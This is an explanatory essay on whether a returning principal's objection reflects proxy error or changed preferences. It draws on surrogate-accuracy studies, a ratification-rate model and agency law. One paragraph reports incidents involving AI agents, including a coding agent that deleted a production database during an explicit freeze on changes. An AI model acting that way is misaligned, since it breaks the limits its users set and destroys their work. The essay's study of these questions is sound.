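# Proxy error or changed preference: explaining a returning principal's disagreement

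## The dispute between a returning principal and a proxy

People often leave decisions to someone else for a while. A daughter speaks with her father's surgeon, or a piece of software orders the groceries. Whoever decides is the proxy, and the person they decide for is the principal. Most of the time the principal is within reach, and a phone call can clear up a misunderstanding. An absence is a period in which nobody can ask the principal anything, because of travel, illness or lost capacity, so the proxy has to work from what it already knows. When the principal comes back and objects to the result, the proxy may have misjudged what the principal wanted, or the principal may have since come to want something else, and the objection sounds the same in both cases.

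Suppose Ana leaves for fourteen months and is out of contact the whole time. In month eight, her proxy sells her house. When she returns in month fourteen and hears of the sale, she says she would have kept the house. Three dates matter here: departure, the last moment anyone could have asked her; decision time, month eight, when the proxy acted; and return, month fourteen, when she gives her verdict. Her verdict is about month eight, but she gives it six months later, and her preferences may have changed in between.

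The usual standard for such a decision is substituted judgment, which requires the proxy to choose what the principal would have chosen. The idea comes from law and medical ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes the surrogate's task as reconstructing what the patient would have wanted in the circumstances if competent to decide. The main alternative is the best-interests standard, under which the surrogate asks what would be good for the patient. On the orthodox legal view, surrogates should use this standard only when they know too little about the patient's wishes.

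Ana never lost her capacity, so for her the exercise is simpler to state. What would she have said in month eight if the proxy had got her on the telephone and told her all it knew about the house, the buyer and her bank balance? That imagined answer is what she wanted at decision time. It is partly hypothetical, since the real Ana may not have given the house a thought all month. A proxy error is a decision that did not match what the principal wanted at decision time. A preference change is a lasting difference between what the principal wanted at one date and at a later one. (Whether month eight is the right date to judge by is itself open to dispute, but the terms need a fixed point.)

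### What could explain Ana's objection

Suppose Ana is sincere. At least five things could lie behind her verdict:

- The proxy misjudged her. She wanted to keep the house all along, and the proxy believed otherwise.
- Her wishes changed before the sale. She left willing to sell, came to want the house in month five, say, and the proxy went on serving the woman who had left.
- Her wishes changed after the sale. In month eight she would have agreed to it.
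- Her answer is unsteady. She says "keep" on the day she returns and might say "sell" a week later, with no lasting change behind either reply.
- She is judging with facts that nobody had in month eight. House prices have climbed, or the job that would have taken her to another city has fallen through. She cares about the same things as before, and they now point the other way.

Medicine has the best figures on simple misjudgment by proxies. Nobody can find out what incapacitated patients want at the time, so most researchers use hypothetical scenarios, according to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* They ask patients which treatments they would want after, say, a major stroke, and separately ask each patient's surrogate to predict the answers. Sixteen such studies covered 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs. *Promoting advance planning for health care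 and research among older adults* reports that the surrogates were right 68% of the time overall, 79% in scenarios about the patient's current health and 58% in scenarios about dementia. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of similar work, reports agreement ranging from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. No long absence separates the patient's answer from the surrogate's prediction in these studies, so changed preferences can hardly explain the errors, though instability in patients' answers might explain some.

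Some of the misses may come from proxies that read the principal's preferences correctly. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates, mainly white, educated American women, focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. A proxy with that focus might know that Ana wants her house and sell it anyway, because the roof is failing and she needs the money. This is still a proxy error by the definition above, but the proxy understood what Ana wanted. It lacked an instruction about whether her wishes or her welfare came first.

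Changed preferences are separate from proxy error, and some notation makes the difference clear. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) describes an AI agent that keeps a memory of its user's preferences, which may drift. In its notation, $M^*_t$ is what the user really prefers at time $t$, $a_t$ is what the agent does, and $a^*_t$ is the best action given those preferences. With $t$ in months, the proxy erred if $a_8 \neq a^*_8$. Ana's preferences changed if $M^*_0 \neq M^*_8$ or $M^*_8 \neq M^*_{14}$. Her complaint on return amounts to $a_8 \neq a^*_{14}$, which is a different claim from either. Because the best action depends on the facts as well as on preferences, $a^*$ can change between month eight and month fourteen while $M^*$ stays the same, as in the case where house prices rose.

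If Ana's answer is steady and no new facts have come in, her wishes could have run in four ways.

| At departure | In month eight | On return | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep | keep | keep | Proxy error; Ana's wishes never moved |
| sell | keep | keep | Ana changed before the sale, and the proxy acted on an old wish |
| sell | sell | keep | Ana changed after the sale; no proxy error |
| keep | sell | keep | Ana changed twice; the proxy was right about month eight, through insight or luck |

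Her verdict fills in the "on return" column and leaves the other two blank. How much it reveals about them depends on how common each history is. Proxy error and preference change can also overlap in the table. If Ana changed her mind in month five, both occurred, and the change caused the error. With more than two options, they overlap in more cases. Suppose that in month eight she would have wanted the proxy to find a tenant, and that by month fourteen she wants to live in the house herself. The sale was wrong by either wish, and her wishes also changed. So "error or change?" combines two questions, and answering one does not settle the other.

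When a principal answers inconsistently, a disagreement is harder to attribute to proxy error or changed preference, because the principal's own answers are no longer a reliable reference. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (2025) describes this problem in ARIEL, a system that infers from a user's earlier data-sharing decisions whether to grant a new request. Users' earlier decisions sometimes contradicted one another, so ARIEL could apply its logic correctly and still reach the wrong verdict, and it is hard to tell such a case from a fault in the logic. ARIEL also cannot automatically detect that a user's preferences have changed.

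People sometimes find out what they want only when they see something go against it, and this case fits none of the five neatly. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), participants often left out details such as the brand when they asked an agent to buy toothpaste, and spoke up only after watching the agent act against their preference. It is unclear whether they held the preference all along. Similarly, Ana's attachment to the house may have become definite when she heard that it was gone.

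### Why the label matters

If the proxy misjudged what Ana wanted, somebody has to correct its understanding of her preferences, and she may have a claim for her loss. If her preferences changed after the sale, she should give the proxy new instructions, and the sale is no reason to doubt its competence.

Whether the proxy misread Ana or she changed her mind matters for the other decisions it made in those fourteen months. It may have turned down a tenant or cancelled a pension contribution, based on the same picture of her. Those decisions deserve a second look if the proxy misread her, but a change of mind in month eleven would not itself be a reason to revisit them. The difference matters little for the next decision about a house, because in either case the proxy should now believe that Ana wants to keep hers.

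A proxy can also be wrong without being at fault. If Ana had changed her mind in month five, somewhere with no telephone, even a very careful proxy could have missed it. English law makes some allowance for this. Under the UK Parliament's *Guardianship (Missing Persons) Act 2017*, a court can appoint a guardian for a missing person's property, with power to sell it. A person who returns can ask the court to examine the guardian's conduct. The court can order compensation if the guardian exceeded the authority given or failed in a duty, but it can relieve a guardian of liability if they behaved honestly and reasonably.

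The closest official parallel to Ana is an example in the Ministry of Justice's *Guardianship (Missing Persons) Act 2017 Code of Practice* (2019). Claire, acting as guardian for her missing cousin Jasmine, sells Jasmine's house to raise money for Jasmine's children. She sets aside the possibility that Jasmine might be back within three months and find the house convenient to live in. If Jasmine returns in two months and tries to take action over the sale, Claire is not liable for having ignored that possibility. The test is whether it was reasonable for Claire, when she decided, to think that she was acting in Jasmine's best interests. This protects her from being judged in hindsight, but it would not protect her if she had never looked into the children's needs.

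Each wrong label does its own harm. Suppose Ana's preference changed in month eleven, but everyone calls the sale an error. The proxy then learns something false about what Ana wanted in month eight, and she may dismiss someone who understands her well. A proxy that expects blame for later changes in preference will probably also become too cautious, and leave a house empty through two winters when its owner would have wanted it sold.

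The opposite mistake, treating a proxy's error as a change of preference, leaves the cause of the error in place. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) gives a small, clear example. An AI assistant suggested that a user choose audiobooks read by their authors over ones read by celebrities. She never did, but the assistant's memory recorded the suggestion as her preference. When she later asked for another audiobook, all four agents in the test followed the supposed preference without checking, and one cited it to explain its purchase. If she complained and the developers blamed a change of taste, they would correct the entry about narrators but not the process that turns suggestions into preferences. The harm to Ana is more personal. She is told that she has changed when she hasn't, she loses any claim, and the next time she leaves, she entrusts her affairs to someone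 who still misunderstands her.

Treating an unsteady answer as a changed preference is a mistake that is harder to notice. Ana signs a new standing instruction based on a reply she might have reversed by Friday. Treating hindsight as the proxy's error punishes the proxy for bad luck, which American law tries to avoid. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law (text hosted by the Mississippi Secretary of State), an agent who has breached no duty is not liable merely because the principal's property loses value.

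Neither party is neutral about why they disagree, though both may believe what they say. A proxy facing a claim is better off if Ana's preferences have changed, while Ana is better off if the proxy never understood her.

### Where the dispute arises

The real cases closest to Ana's involve owners who cannot be reached. English guardianship covers people whose whereabouts are unknown and people who cannot communicate decisions for reasons beyond their control other than illness, such as hostages. A traveller with time to prepare would more likely sign a power of attorney. The American model law provides for principals who are missing, detained or unable to return to the United States, and the passage of time alone does not weaken the agent's authority unless the document sets a limit. Ana's proxy would therefore have the same authority in month eight as on the first day, even if her wishes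 had changed.

The proxy's duties differ between American and English law, however. Under the American text, an agent must follow the principal's reasonable expectations as far as the agent actually knows them, and otherwise act in the principal's best interest. The drafters' comment links this order to a preference for substituted judgment. The Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2023) uses the same order. An English guardian must consider the missing person's wishes but need not decide as that person would have decided. The same sale could therefore be a proxy error, in the sense used here, and still be lawful in England. In practice, English guardians may reason much as American agents do. In another of the Ministry of Justice's examples, a guardian considers selling her missing brother's coin collection, which costs money to insure and store. She asks the family, who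 agree that he would go to great lengths to keep it, and she keeps it.

Some disputes over a sold house fall outside this topic. Vice reported on a Florida woman who spent three years trying to get out of a guardianship and lost her house to a buyer who worked at the facility where she lived. She was there to object the whole time, so whatever went wrong was not caused by the difficulty of guessing an absent person's wishes.

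In medicine, the returning principal is a patient who regains capacity. *Retrospective agreement and consent to neurocritical care is influenced by functional outcome* (Kiphuth, Köhrmann and colleagues, 2010) followed 704 patients from a neurological intensive care unit and asked them or their relatives, a year after the hospital stay, whether they agreed with the treatment in retrospect. Among patients who had regained their independence, 91% did. Agreement depended on how well the patient had recovered, which nobody could have known at admission, so the answers reflect a good deal of hindsight. In *Spontaneous intracerebral hemorrhage*, on surgery for bleeding in the brain, 52 of 58 respondents approved of the operation afterwards. All 27 patients who answered for themselves approved, and the six respondents who did not were relatives answering for a patient. This is somewhat reassuring,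 but patients well enough to fill in a questionnaire are likely to be those who recovered best.

When the proxy is an AI agent, the principal may be absent for only minutes, and the agent could often have asked before acting. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 695 documented incidents and concluded that what a user can see, stop or undo depends on how much the agent completes between the points where the user takes part. One journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31. In another incident, a coding agent from Replit deleted a founder's production database during an explicit freeze on changes. The founder's instruction was in force when the agent acted, so a later change of mind does not explain his disagreement.

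Agents that remember their users for months are closer to Ana's proxy. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, argues that an agent should stop acting on a preference whose authority has lapsed. Existing tests of preference-following treat closer adherence as better, and none gives credit to an agent that correctly declines to apply a preference its user no longer has. A proxy that sold Ana's house because of what she wanted when she left would get full marks on such tests, even if she had changed her mind by month five.

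## How much a disagreement on return reveals

Ana's objection could have arisen in several ways. Which is most likely depends on how often proxies misjudge people and how often people change their minds afterwards. To see how the two rates combine, suppose a hundred principals like Ana each left a house with a proxy, who either sold it or kept it, then came back and said whether they agreed with the decision.

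Let $a$ be the chance that the proxy's decision matched what the principal wanted at decision time, and $c$ the chance that the principal's wishes changed between then and return. A change before the decision does not count towards $c$, but it lowers $a$ if the proxy misses it, as in the month-five version of Ana's story. Assume that principals give steady answers, have learned no new facts, and are as likely to change their wishes after a right decision as after a wrong one. The last of these, the independence assumption, is probably false in many real cases.

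With only two options, anyone who changes must switch to the other one. A principal will therefore approve if the proxy was right and the principal's wishes stayed the same, which has probability $a(1-c)$. A principal will also approve if the proxy was wrong and the principal later came to want what it had done, which has probability $(1-a)c$. The sum is the ratification rate, the share of principals who approve on return:

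$$q = a(1-c) + (1-a)c$$

Everyone else objects:

$$1-q = (1-a)(1-c) + ac$$

Here $(1-a)(1-c)$ is the share who object because the proxy was wrong, and $ac$ is the share who object because they have changed. The table shows this calculation for two groups of a hundred principals.

| What happened | Verdict | $a=0.9$, $c=0.2$ | $a=0.8$, $c=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy right, no change | approves | 72 | 72 |
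| Proxy wrong, principal changed | approves | 2 | 2 |
| Proxy wrong, no change | objects | 8 | 18 |
| Proxy right, principal changed | objects | 18 | 8 |

In both groups, 74 principals approve and 26 object. Proxy error explains 8 of the 26 objections (about 31%) in the group whose proxies are right 90% of the time, and 18 (about 69%) in the group whose proxies are right 80% of the time.

The two groups match because the disagreement rate is $e + c - 2ec$, where $e = 1-a$ is the proxies' error rate, and this formula gives the same result when $e$ and $c$ are swapped. It is therefore impossible to tell from a tally of verdicts, however large, which rate is which. If the rates are known, a single objection is more likely to come from error when $e > c$ and from change when $c > e$.

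As long as proxies err less than half the time and fewer than half of principals change their preferences, neither rate can exceed the disagreement rate. When 26% of principals object, the proxies' accuracy could be anywhere from 74%, if no preferences changed, to 100%, if every objection came from a change. That range is wide, but it rules out a proxy error rate of 40%.

### Wrong decisions that principals approve

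The term $(1-a)c$ is easy to forget. Suppose Ana wanted to keep the house in month eight, the proxy sold it anyway, and by month fourteen she has decided to live abroad. She comes home, hears of the sale and thanks the proxy. Because she approves, her reaction doesn't reveal that the proxy misread her in month eight.

Only 2 of the 74 approvals in the table are of this kind, but the share grows as proxies get worse and principals change more. With $a = 0.68$ and $c = 0.3$, both plausible for medical decisions, about 57% of principals approve, and about one in six of those approvals is for a wrong decision.

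Changes of mind do not always lower a proxy's ratification rate, either. Rearranging the formula gives

$$q - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2c)\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

so changes pull the rate towards one half from whichever side it starts. A good proxy gets fewer approvals than it has earned, while a proxy that is wrong more often than right gets more.

### Working back to the proxy's accuracy

Someone who knows both $q$ and $c$ can solve for the proxies' accuracy:

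$$a = \frac{q-c}{1-2c}$$

With $q = 0.74$, this gives 0.9 if 20% of principals changed and 0.8 if 10% did, as it should. Estimating $c$ requires data other than the verdicts, such as answers from similar people asked the same question at two dates.

At $c = 0.5$ the formula divides by zero. Half the principals the proxy was right about have switched, and so have half of those it was wrong about. Half of all principals therefore approve however accurate the proxy was, so their verdicts contain no information about its accuracy.

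The estimate becomes unreliable well before that point. If proxies are right 90% of the time and we collect a hundred verdicts, the standard error on the corrected accuracy is about 5 percentage points when 10% of principals change. When 40% change, it is about 25 points, and the estimate is close to useless. Small errors in $c$ also matter more at the higher rate. If 58% of principals approve and the true $c$ is 0.40, the corrected accuracy is 0.90, but assuming a $c$ of 0.42 gives an accuracy of 1.00, and assuming 0.38 gives 0.83.

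With more than two options, the principal approves fewer wrong decisions by accident. A principal whose wish has changed may want a third option, such as a tenant, and still object to what the proxy did. The $(1-a)c$ term must then be multiplied by the chance that the new wish matches the proxy's choice.

### When accuracy and change go together

Independence fails if the people whom proxies misjudge are also the people who tend to change. This could happen because someone with only a vague idea of what they want is hard to predict and has little reason to stick to their first answer. There is some evidence that such people change more. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) describes a trial in which patients with no clear initial preference about where to die were the most likely to change.

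To allow for this, let $c_R$ be the chance of a change after a right decision and $c_W$ the chance after a wrong one. The ratification rate becomes

$$q = a(1-c_R) + (1-a)c_W$$

Suppose proxies are right 80% of the time, and 15% of principals change their preferences after a right decision but 40% do after a wrong one. Overall, 20% change. Principals ratify 76% of decisions, whereas they would ratify 68% if changes were independent of whether the proxy was right. The simple correction, with $q = 0.76$ and $c = 0.2$, gives an accuracy of 93%. This is 13 points too high because principals are more likely to change after a wrong decision, and so come to like it. The correction underestimates accuracy if principals instead tend to turn against decisions they would once have welcomed.

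The proxy's decision may also change the principal's preference, for instance if Ana gets used to living without a house. In that case, no amount of background data on how often people's preferences change will give the right $c_R$ and $c_W$, because the preferences of people who never had a proxy decide for them change at different rates.

Without assuming independence, we can still bound the proxies' accuracy. A principal's verdict can differ from what they wanted at decision time only if they changed, so accuracy differs from the ratification rate by at most $c$, the share of principals who changed. If 76% approve and 20% have changed, accuracy is between 56% and 96%.

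### How accurate medical surrogates are

End-of-life medicine has the most evidence on $a$. The 68% accuracy given earlier for patients' surrogates comes from *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review by David Shalowitz and colleagues that covered 16 studies, with 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired responses. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin, nor were surrogates more accurate if they had already discussed treatment with the patient.

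Because patient and surrogate answer at about the same time, these results help estimate $a$ but provide little information about $q$. The review's 68% therefore does not predict how many patients will approve of their surrogates' decisions when they recover. If 20% of patients changed their preferences in the meantime, and independence held, the formula would give 61%. To measure $q$, researchers have to ask patients after the event, as some have done with psychiatric treatment.

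The 68% figure could be too high or too low as an estimate of $a$. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, by the same team, argues that surrogates may do worse in real life, when they are frightened or grieving and have to take in unfamiliar medical facts. The figure could be too low because patients' own answers are unsteady, which limits how high measured accuracy can be.

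Predicting what someone would choose is also a different task from deciding for them. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, had 153 people in relationships make hypothetical end-of-life decisions for themselves and for their partners, and separately predict what their partners would choose. A surrogate may predict that the patient would refuse a treatment and still accept it for them, so prediction accuracy only approximates $a$.

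The 68% is an average over very different results. Among the studies tabulated in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, Dening's study of 60 pairs found that surrogates were right 39% of the time, and 51% of the time about the patient's current state of health. In Volandes's experiment with 14 pairs, all the surrogates who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with 33% of those who heard only a verbal description. An experiment that small can't establish much, but the result suggests that some surrogates go wrong because they picture the illness differently from the patient.

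The evidence on talking beforehand is more mixed than the 2006 review suggests. Sulmasy's 1998 study of 300 pairs found that the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high when the patient had spoken in detail with the surrogate about end-of-life care. Moorman's 2009 study of 2,750 couples found no gain from informal conversations or from formally appointing a surrogate. Perhaps the level of detail matters, and most conversations aren't very detailed.

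*I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) provides newer figures from a Swiss survey of 667 people aged 50 and over whose partners answered the same survey. Between 35% and 81% of respondents knew their partner's preference, depending on the item. They averaged 1.9 correct answers on three questions about medical treatment. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well, which is optimistic, though those who felt sure were more accurate.

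The Swiss survey also shows how much $a$ depends on how the options are divided. Respondents used a four-point scale to rate how important eleven aspects of dying, such as avoiding overtreatment, were to their partner. On average, they matched the partner's exact rating on 5.1 of the eleven, an accuracy of 46%. When Meier and colleagues counted a match whenever both ratings fell on the same side, "important" or "not important", the average rose to 8.6, or 78%.

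A proxy can have a high $a$ without knowing the person. Shalowitz and colleagues tested a crude rule that assumed every patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates facing the same scenarios were right in 78.4%. Something similar seems to hold in Switzerland, where guessing the majority's answer to the three treatment questions would have scored about 2.2 out of 3, compared with the partners' 1.9. Partners could also answer "don't know", which may explain part of the gap. A proxy that always chose what most people want could be right fairly often, but all its mistakes would affect principals whose wishes are unusual.

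### How often treatment preferences change

Evidence on $c$ is harder to use, because researchers disagree about what to count as a change. *Stability of end-of-life preferences* (Auriemma, Nguyen and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 24 studies and found that in 17 of them, more than 70% of preferences were stable. Murali and colleagues reviewed 25 later studies with 5,711 seriously ill patients and call preferences unstable. In 10 of those studies, more than half of the patients changed their preferences.

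These reviews conflict less than they seem to. Murali and colleagues counted a patient as changed if the answer moved at least once, even if it later moved back, and when a study gave several estimates, they used the highest. The formula instead uses the share of people whose wish at return differs from their wish at decision time. In a study with seven interviews, the most in their review, suppose one patient in five switches between each interview and the next. About 74% would change at least once, but only 48% would end with a different answer from their first.

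The number of interviews does seem to account for much of the result. Among the 15 studies that Murali and colleagues rated as good, each extra assessment was associated with an increase of about 7 percentage points in the share of patients who changed their wishes. The length of follow-up made no detectable difference. If wishes mostly drifted over time, longer studies should find more change, so some of the recorded change may come from inconsistent answers. But 15 studies may be too few to detect a real effect of time.

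Frequent interviews can show preferences shifting back and forth. In one cohort, 189 people aged 60 or over with advanced cancer, heart failure or chronic lung disease gave interviews at least every four months for up to two years. The researchers asked whether they would undergo burdensome treatment for a chance to avoid death. For 35%, willingness rose and then fell, or fell and then rose. The share was 48% when the question involved a risk of physical disability and 49% when it involved a risk of cognitive disability. These reversals were common even among people whose health had not changed.

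The 35% should not be used as $c$ in the formula. It includes people who became less willing and then more willing again, who might end where they began and so would not count towards $c$. It also leaves out anyone who moved steadily from yes to no, because their path was consistent, even though they would count towards $c$.

Studies that compare answers from two dates come closer to what the formula requires. *National End-of-Life-Treatment Preferences are Stable Over Time* (Skolarus, Lin and colleagues, 2022) used a survey that asked older Americans in 2012 and again in 2018 whether they would accept life-prolonging treatment at the end of life if they were severely disabled or in severe pain. About 86% gave the same answer both times in the disability scenario and 76% in the pain scenario, so $c$ is roughly 0.14 and 0.24. Murali and colleagues mention another study, also with two assessments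 over six years, in which fewer than a quarter of patients changed their goals.

Other long surveys also show low rates of change. Lou, Bern-Klug and Liu (2021), in *Change of Health and Change of Preferences on Life-Sustaining Treatment*, followed 5,646 older Americans who had reported whether their living will asked for limits on treatment. Over eight years, 700 (about 12%) changed their preference. That may understate how often wishes changed, since people can change their minds without rewriting a document. In *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment*, a Spanish study, 86% of patients kept their preferences. Illness and the death of a relative affected preferences, but age, sex and time in hospital did not.

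How often people's preferences change also depends on what they are asked about. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* reports how frail older people rated the importance of various aims up to three times in 24 weeks. Only 61% gave a stable answer about extending life, compared with at least 80% for each of comfort, independence and three other aims. A proxy deciding whether to prolong someone's life is therefore judging the least stable of these preferences.

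A group's average preferences can stay stable even when many individuals change theirs. *Pandemic Effects on Stability of End-of-Life Preferences and Patient-Surrogate Dyad Congruence* (2024) compared dialysis patients' answers before and during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the proportion who wanted comfort care only did not change. Yet Murali and colleagues list the study among those in which more than half of the patients changed at least once. Presumably, changes in opposite directions cancelled out. We therefore can't infer anything definite about $c$ from a report that "preferences were stable" in a group.

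How often people change their minds also depends on their original answer. In the American survey that Skolarus and colleagues analysed, 92% of people who had rejected treatment in 2012 gave the same answer in 2018 for the disability scenario, and 86% did for the pain scenario. People who had accepted treatment must have been much less consistent. If they made up the same share of the group as in the national sample, which was 16% for disability and 27% for pain, then about half of them gave the opposite answer in 2018. This rough calculation puts $c$ for these people close to 0.5, where their verdicts would contain almost no information about the proxy.

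*Design of, and enrollment in, the palliative care communication research initiative*, which describes a study of patients with advanced cancer, makes the similar point that people move from aggressive treatment towards comfort care far more often than they move back. This breaks independence in a predictable direction. A proxy who refuses treatment the patient wanted has a fair chance of approval later, but a patient who wanted comfort care and was treated will probably still object. Counting objections would therefore make a proxy who overtreats look worse than one who undertreats, even if both make the same number of mistakes.

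### Combining the medical figures

Researchers rarely measure proxy error and preference change in the same people, but *The congruence between the preferred and actual places of death* found both to be common among 410 terminal cancer patients in China and their family caregivers. At the first interview, caregivers correctly named where the patient wanted to die in 291 pairs, or 71%, whereas guessing "at home" for everybody would have been right for 84%. Agreement beyond chance was only 0.21, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. By the last month of life, the share of patients who wanted to die at home had fallen from 83.7% to 68.1%, so at least 15.6% of the patients must have changed their preference.

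Surrogates err about 32% of the time on the treatment decisions in the larger reviews, and preferences changed 14% to 24% of the time in the six-year American survey. If both rates applied to the same patients, and errors were independent of changes of mind, error would explain between 60% and 74% of disagreements. Changes of mind would explain more disagreements than error only if more than 32% of patients changed their minds, which may happen with questions about extending life. These percentages are suggestive at best, because unsteady answers inflate both rates and the rates come from different people.

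They also fit poorly with what patients report after recovering. Under independence, the ratification rate always lies between $a$ and $1-a$, so surrogates who are right 68% of the time should never get more than 68% approval. Kiphuth and colleagues found a much higher rate, 91%, among patients who had regained functional independence. Perhaps nearly any patient would have endorsed most of those decisions, so $a$ was much higher than in the hypothetical scenarios. Hindsight may instead have raised the figure, or the patients may have come to want what they had been given. We can't distinguish these explanations from the 91% figure alone.

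## Judging the proxy by what the principal wanted when it acted

To say that a proxy is right 68% of the time, somebody has to decide which wishes count as the right answer. When patient and surrogate answer at about the same time, the choice hardly matters. Ana was away for fourteen months, and at least four sets of wishes could serve as ground truth, the standard against which the proxy's decision is right or wrong:

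- what she wanted at departure, when she could last give instructions;
- what she wanted at decision time, in month eight;
- what she wants on return;
- what she would want after ideal reflection, with every relevant fact in front of her, no muddled reasoning and unlimited time to think.

Suppose the principal was willing to sell the house when she left but later decided she wanted to keep it. The sale's score then depends on what we use as ground truth and when she changed her mind.

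| Ground truth | Ana changed in month five | Ana changed in month eleven |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes at departure | right | right |
| Wishes at decision time | wrong | right |
| Wishes on return | wrong | wrong |
| Wishes after ideal reflection | unknown | unknown |

AI researchers face the same choice. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points out that existing training methods represent a person's preferences as one fixed reward function, a formula that scores outcomes. If the preferences change, it is unclear whether the system should serve past, present or future ones, and the paper compares eight possible answers. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers using the latest preferences, earlier ones, or some combination.

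Combining Ana's earlier and later preferences requires someone to set the weights, a difficulty that *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) raises about adding up the preferences of a person's past, present and future selves. Even if every month counts equally, the proxy's score would depend mostly on when the counting stops. If the counting stops at her return, a change of mind in month five gives nine months of "keep" against five of "sell", and a change in month eleven gives three against eleven. If it also includes the twenty years after her return, in which she goes on wanting the house, "keep" wins either way.

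### The case for decision time

The proxy decides for Ana only because she can't. If she had been at home in month eight, she would have acted on the wishes she had that month, not on her earlier or later ones. A proxy whose decision matches those wishes gives her the result she would have had without the absence, which is roughly the purpose of substituted judgment.

Judging the proxy by the principal's wishes at departure holds it to wishes it actually heard, but ignores a later change of mind just because she couldn't communicate it, whereas a principal within reach can cancel an instruction at any time. Under this standard, the sale would count as right even if Ana had wanted to keep the house since month five.

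One serious exception is that Ana may have meant to bind her later self, as in "Sell it, even if I write in the spring and beg you not to." *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that aligning an AI system with a snapshot of someone's preferences may misrepresent their longer-term commitments. Ana's preferences at the time the proxy acts are also a snapshot. After an instruction like that, what she wants in month eight shouldn't automatically override it. But most instructions aren't meant to be binding. Someone who says "sell if you get a good offer" is describing what she wants now, and expects to be able to take it back.

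If we judge the proxy by what Ana wants on her return, the judgment depends on when she comes home. Suppose her preferences changed in month eleven. The sale would have counted as right if she had returned in month ten, but it counts as wrong because she returned in month fourteen, even though the proxy made the same decision on the same evidence. Ana may have a claim on other grounds, such as having to live with the result, but her view on return is a poor measure of how well the proxy understood her in month eight.

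Ideal reflection would at least filter out bad moods and false beliefs. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* discusses a modest version, in which an AI system satisfies the preferences a person would have if they were better informed. This would correct a mistake about house prices, but somebody would still have to choose a date if Ana's values had really changed, because she could be equally well informed in months eight and fourteen and want different things. The fuller version is also nearly impossible to check, because a proxy that was keen to sell could always claim that Ana would have agreed after enough thought. A proxy that reasons this way is close to deciding by her best interests.

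### Accuracy, reasonableness and what to do now

People who ask whether the proxy was right may be asking whether the sale matched what Ana wanted in month eight. They may be asking whether the sale was reasonable, given what the proxy knew or could have found out. Or they may want to know what should happen now and who decides.

A proxy can be accurate without being reasonable. Suppose it never opened Ana's letter of instructions and sold because it liked the buyer. If she wanted to sell, it was right by luck, and she would be unwise to rely on it again.

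Whether the proxy was accurate or reasonable doesn't settle what should happen now. Suppose the contract lets the seller withdraw within ten days, and Ana comes home on the ninth. She can withdraw even if she wanted the sale when the proxy agreed to it, because the decision is still open and hers to make. But if she says she never wanted to sell, that is only evidence of what she wanted in month eight, and she could be mistaken.

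If Ana changed her mind in month five, the proxy followed her instructions but was wrong about what she wanted when it sold. If it could not have known about the change, the sale was reasonable, and she would gain little by dismissing the proxy, since a careful replacement with the same instructions would probably have sold too. She would do better to arrange more frequent contact next time, or to tell the proxy before she leaves what might change her mind.

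If her preferences changed in month eleven, the sale matched what she wanted when the proxy made it. She can be sorry that the house is gone without having a complaint against anyone, and she may want to buy another.

### Authority and ratification in agency law

American agency law keeps these matters fairly separate. Courts often follow the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the law by a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. Under section 2.01 (American Law Institute, *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, 2006), an agent has actual authority if, when it acts, it reasonably believes from what the principal has communicated that she wants it to act that way. Section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency* prints in full, defines the scope of that authority by the agent's reasonable understanding "when the agent determines how to act". The test is therefore whether the proxy's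 understanding was reasonable when it made the decision, and an honest mistake about Ana's wishes does not by itself deprive it of authority.

Section 2.02 also covers what makes an understanding reasonable. If the proxy knows what Ana means by "a good offer", her meaning prevails, even if a stranger would have taken the words differently. If it doesn't know, it must read them as a reasonable person in its position would, given the context and any circumstances it has notice of. It may infer her objectives from the circumstances in which she appointed it. The proxy therefore forms its understanding in month eight, but much of the evidence it uses dates from her departure.

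In *Defining agency and its scope* (2015), DeMott, a Duke University law professor who served as the Restatement's Reporter, writes that an agent must interpret instructions in light of the principal's present wishes. The agent extends the principal's reach rather than deciding what would be best for her.

This fits the decision-time standard well, but DeMott's account relies partly on the principal's continuing power to send new instructions, and Ana couldn't send any. DeMott discusses *Hollingsworth v. Perry*, in which the US Supreme Court held that the backers of a California ballot initiative were not agents of the state's people, partly because they answered to no one. Ana's proxy answered to no one for fourteen months. But she gave it instructions before she left, and on DeMott's reading a principal can exercise control through an initial statement of authority as well as through later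 instructions.

If Ana changed her mind in month five without telling her proxy, the proxy still had authority to sell the house. Under the American Law Institute's text, a revocation takes effect only when the agent has notice of it, so a private change of heart or an unposted letter is not enough. DeMott notes that earlier consent can still bind a principal to a transaction that she would by then prefer to avoid. The buyer could normally keep the house, even though the sale was inaccurate because Ana no longer wanted it. This seems harsh on her, but the buyer, like the proxy, had no way of knowing that she had changed her mind.

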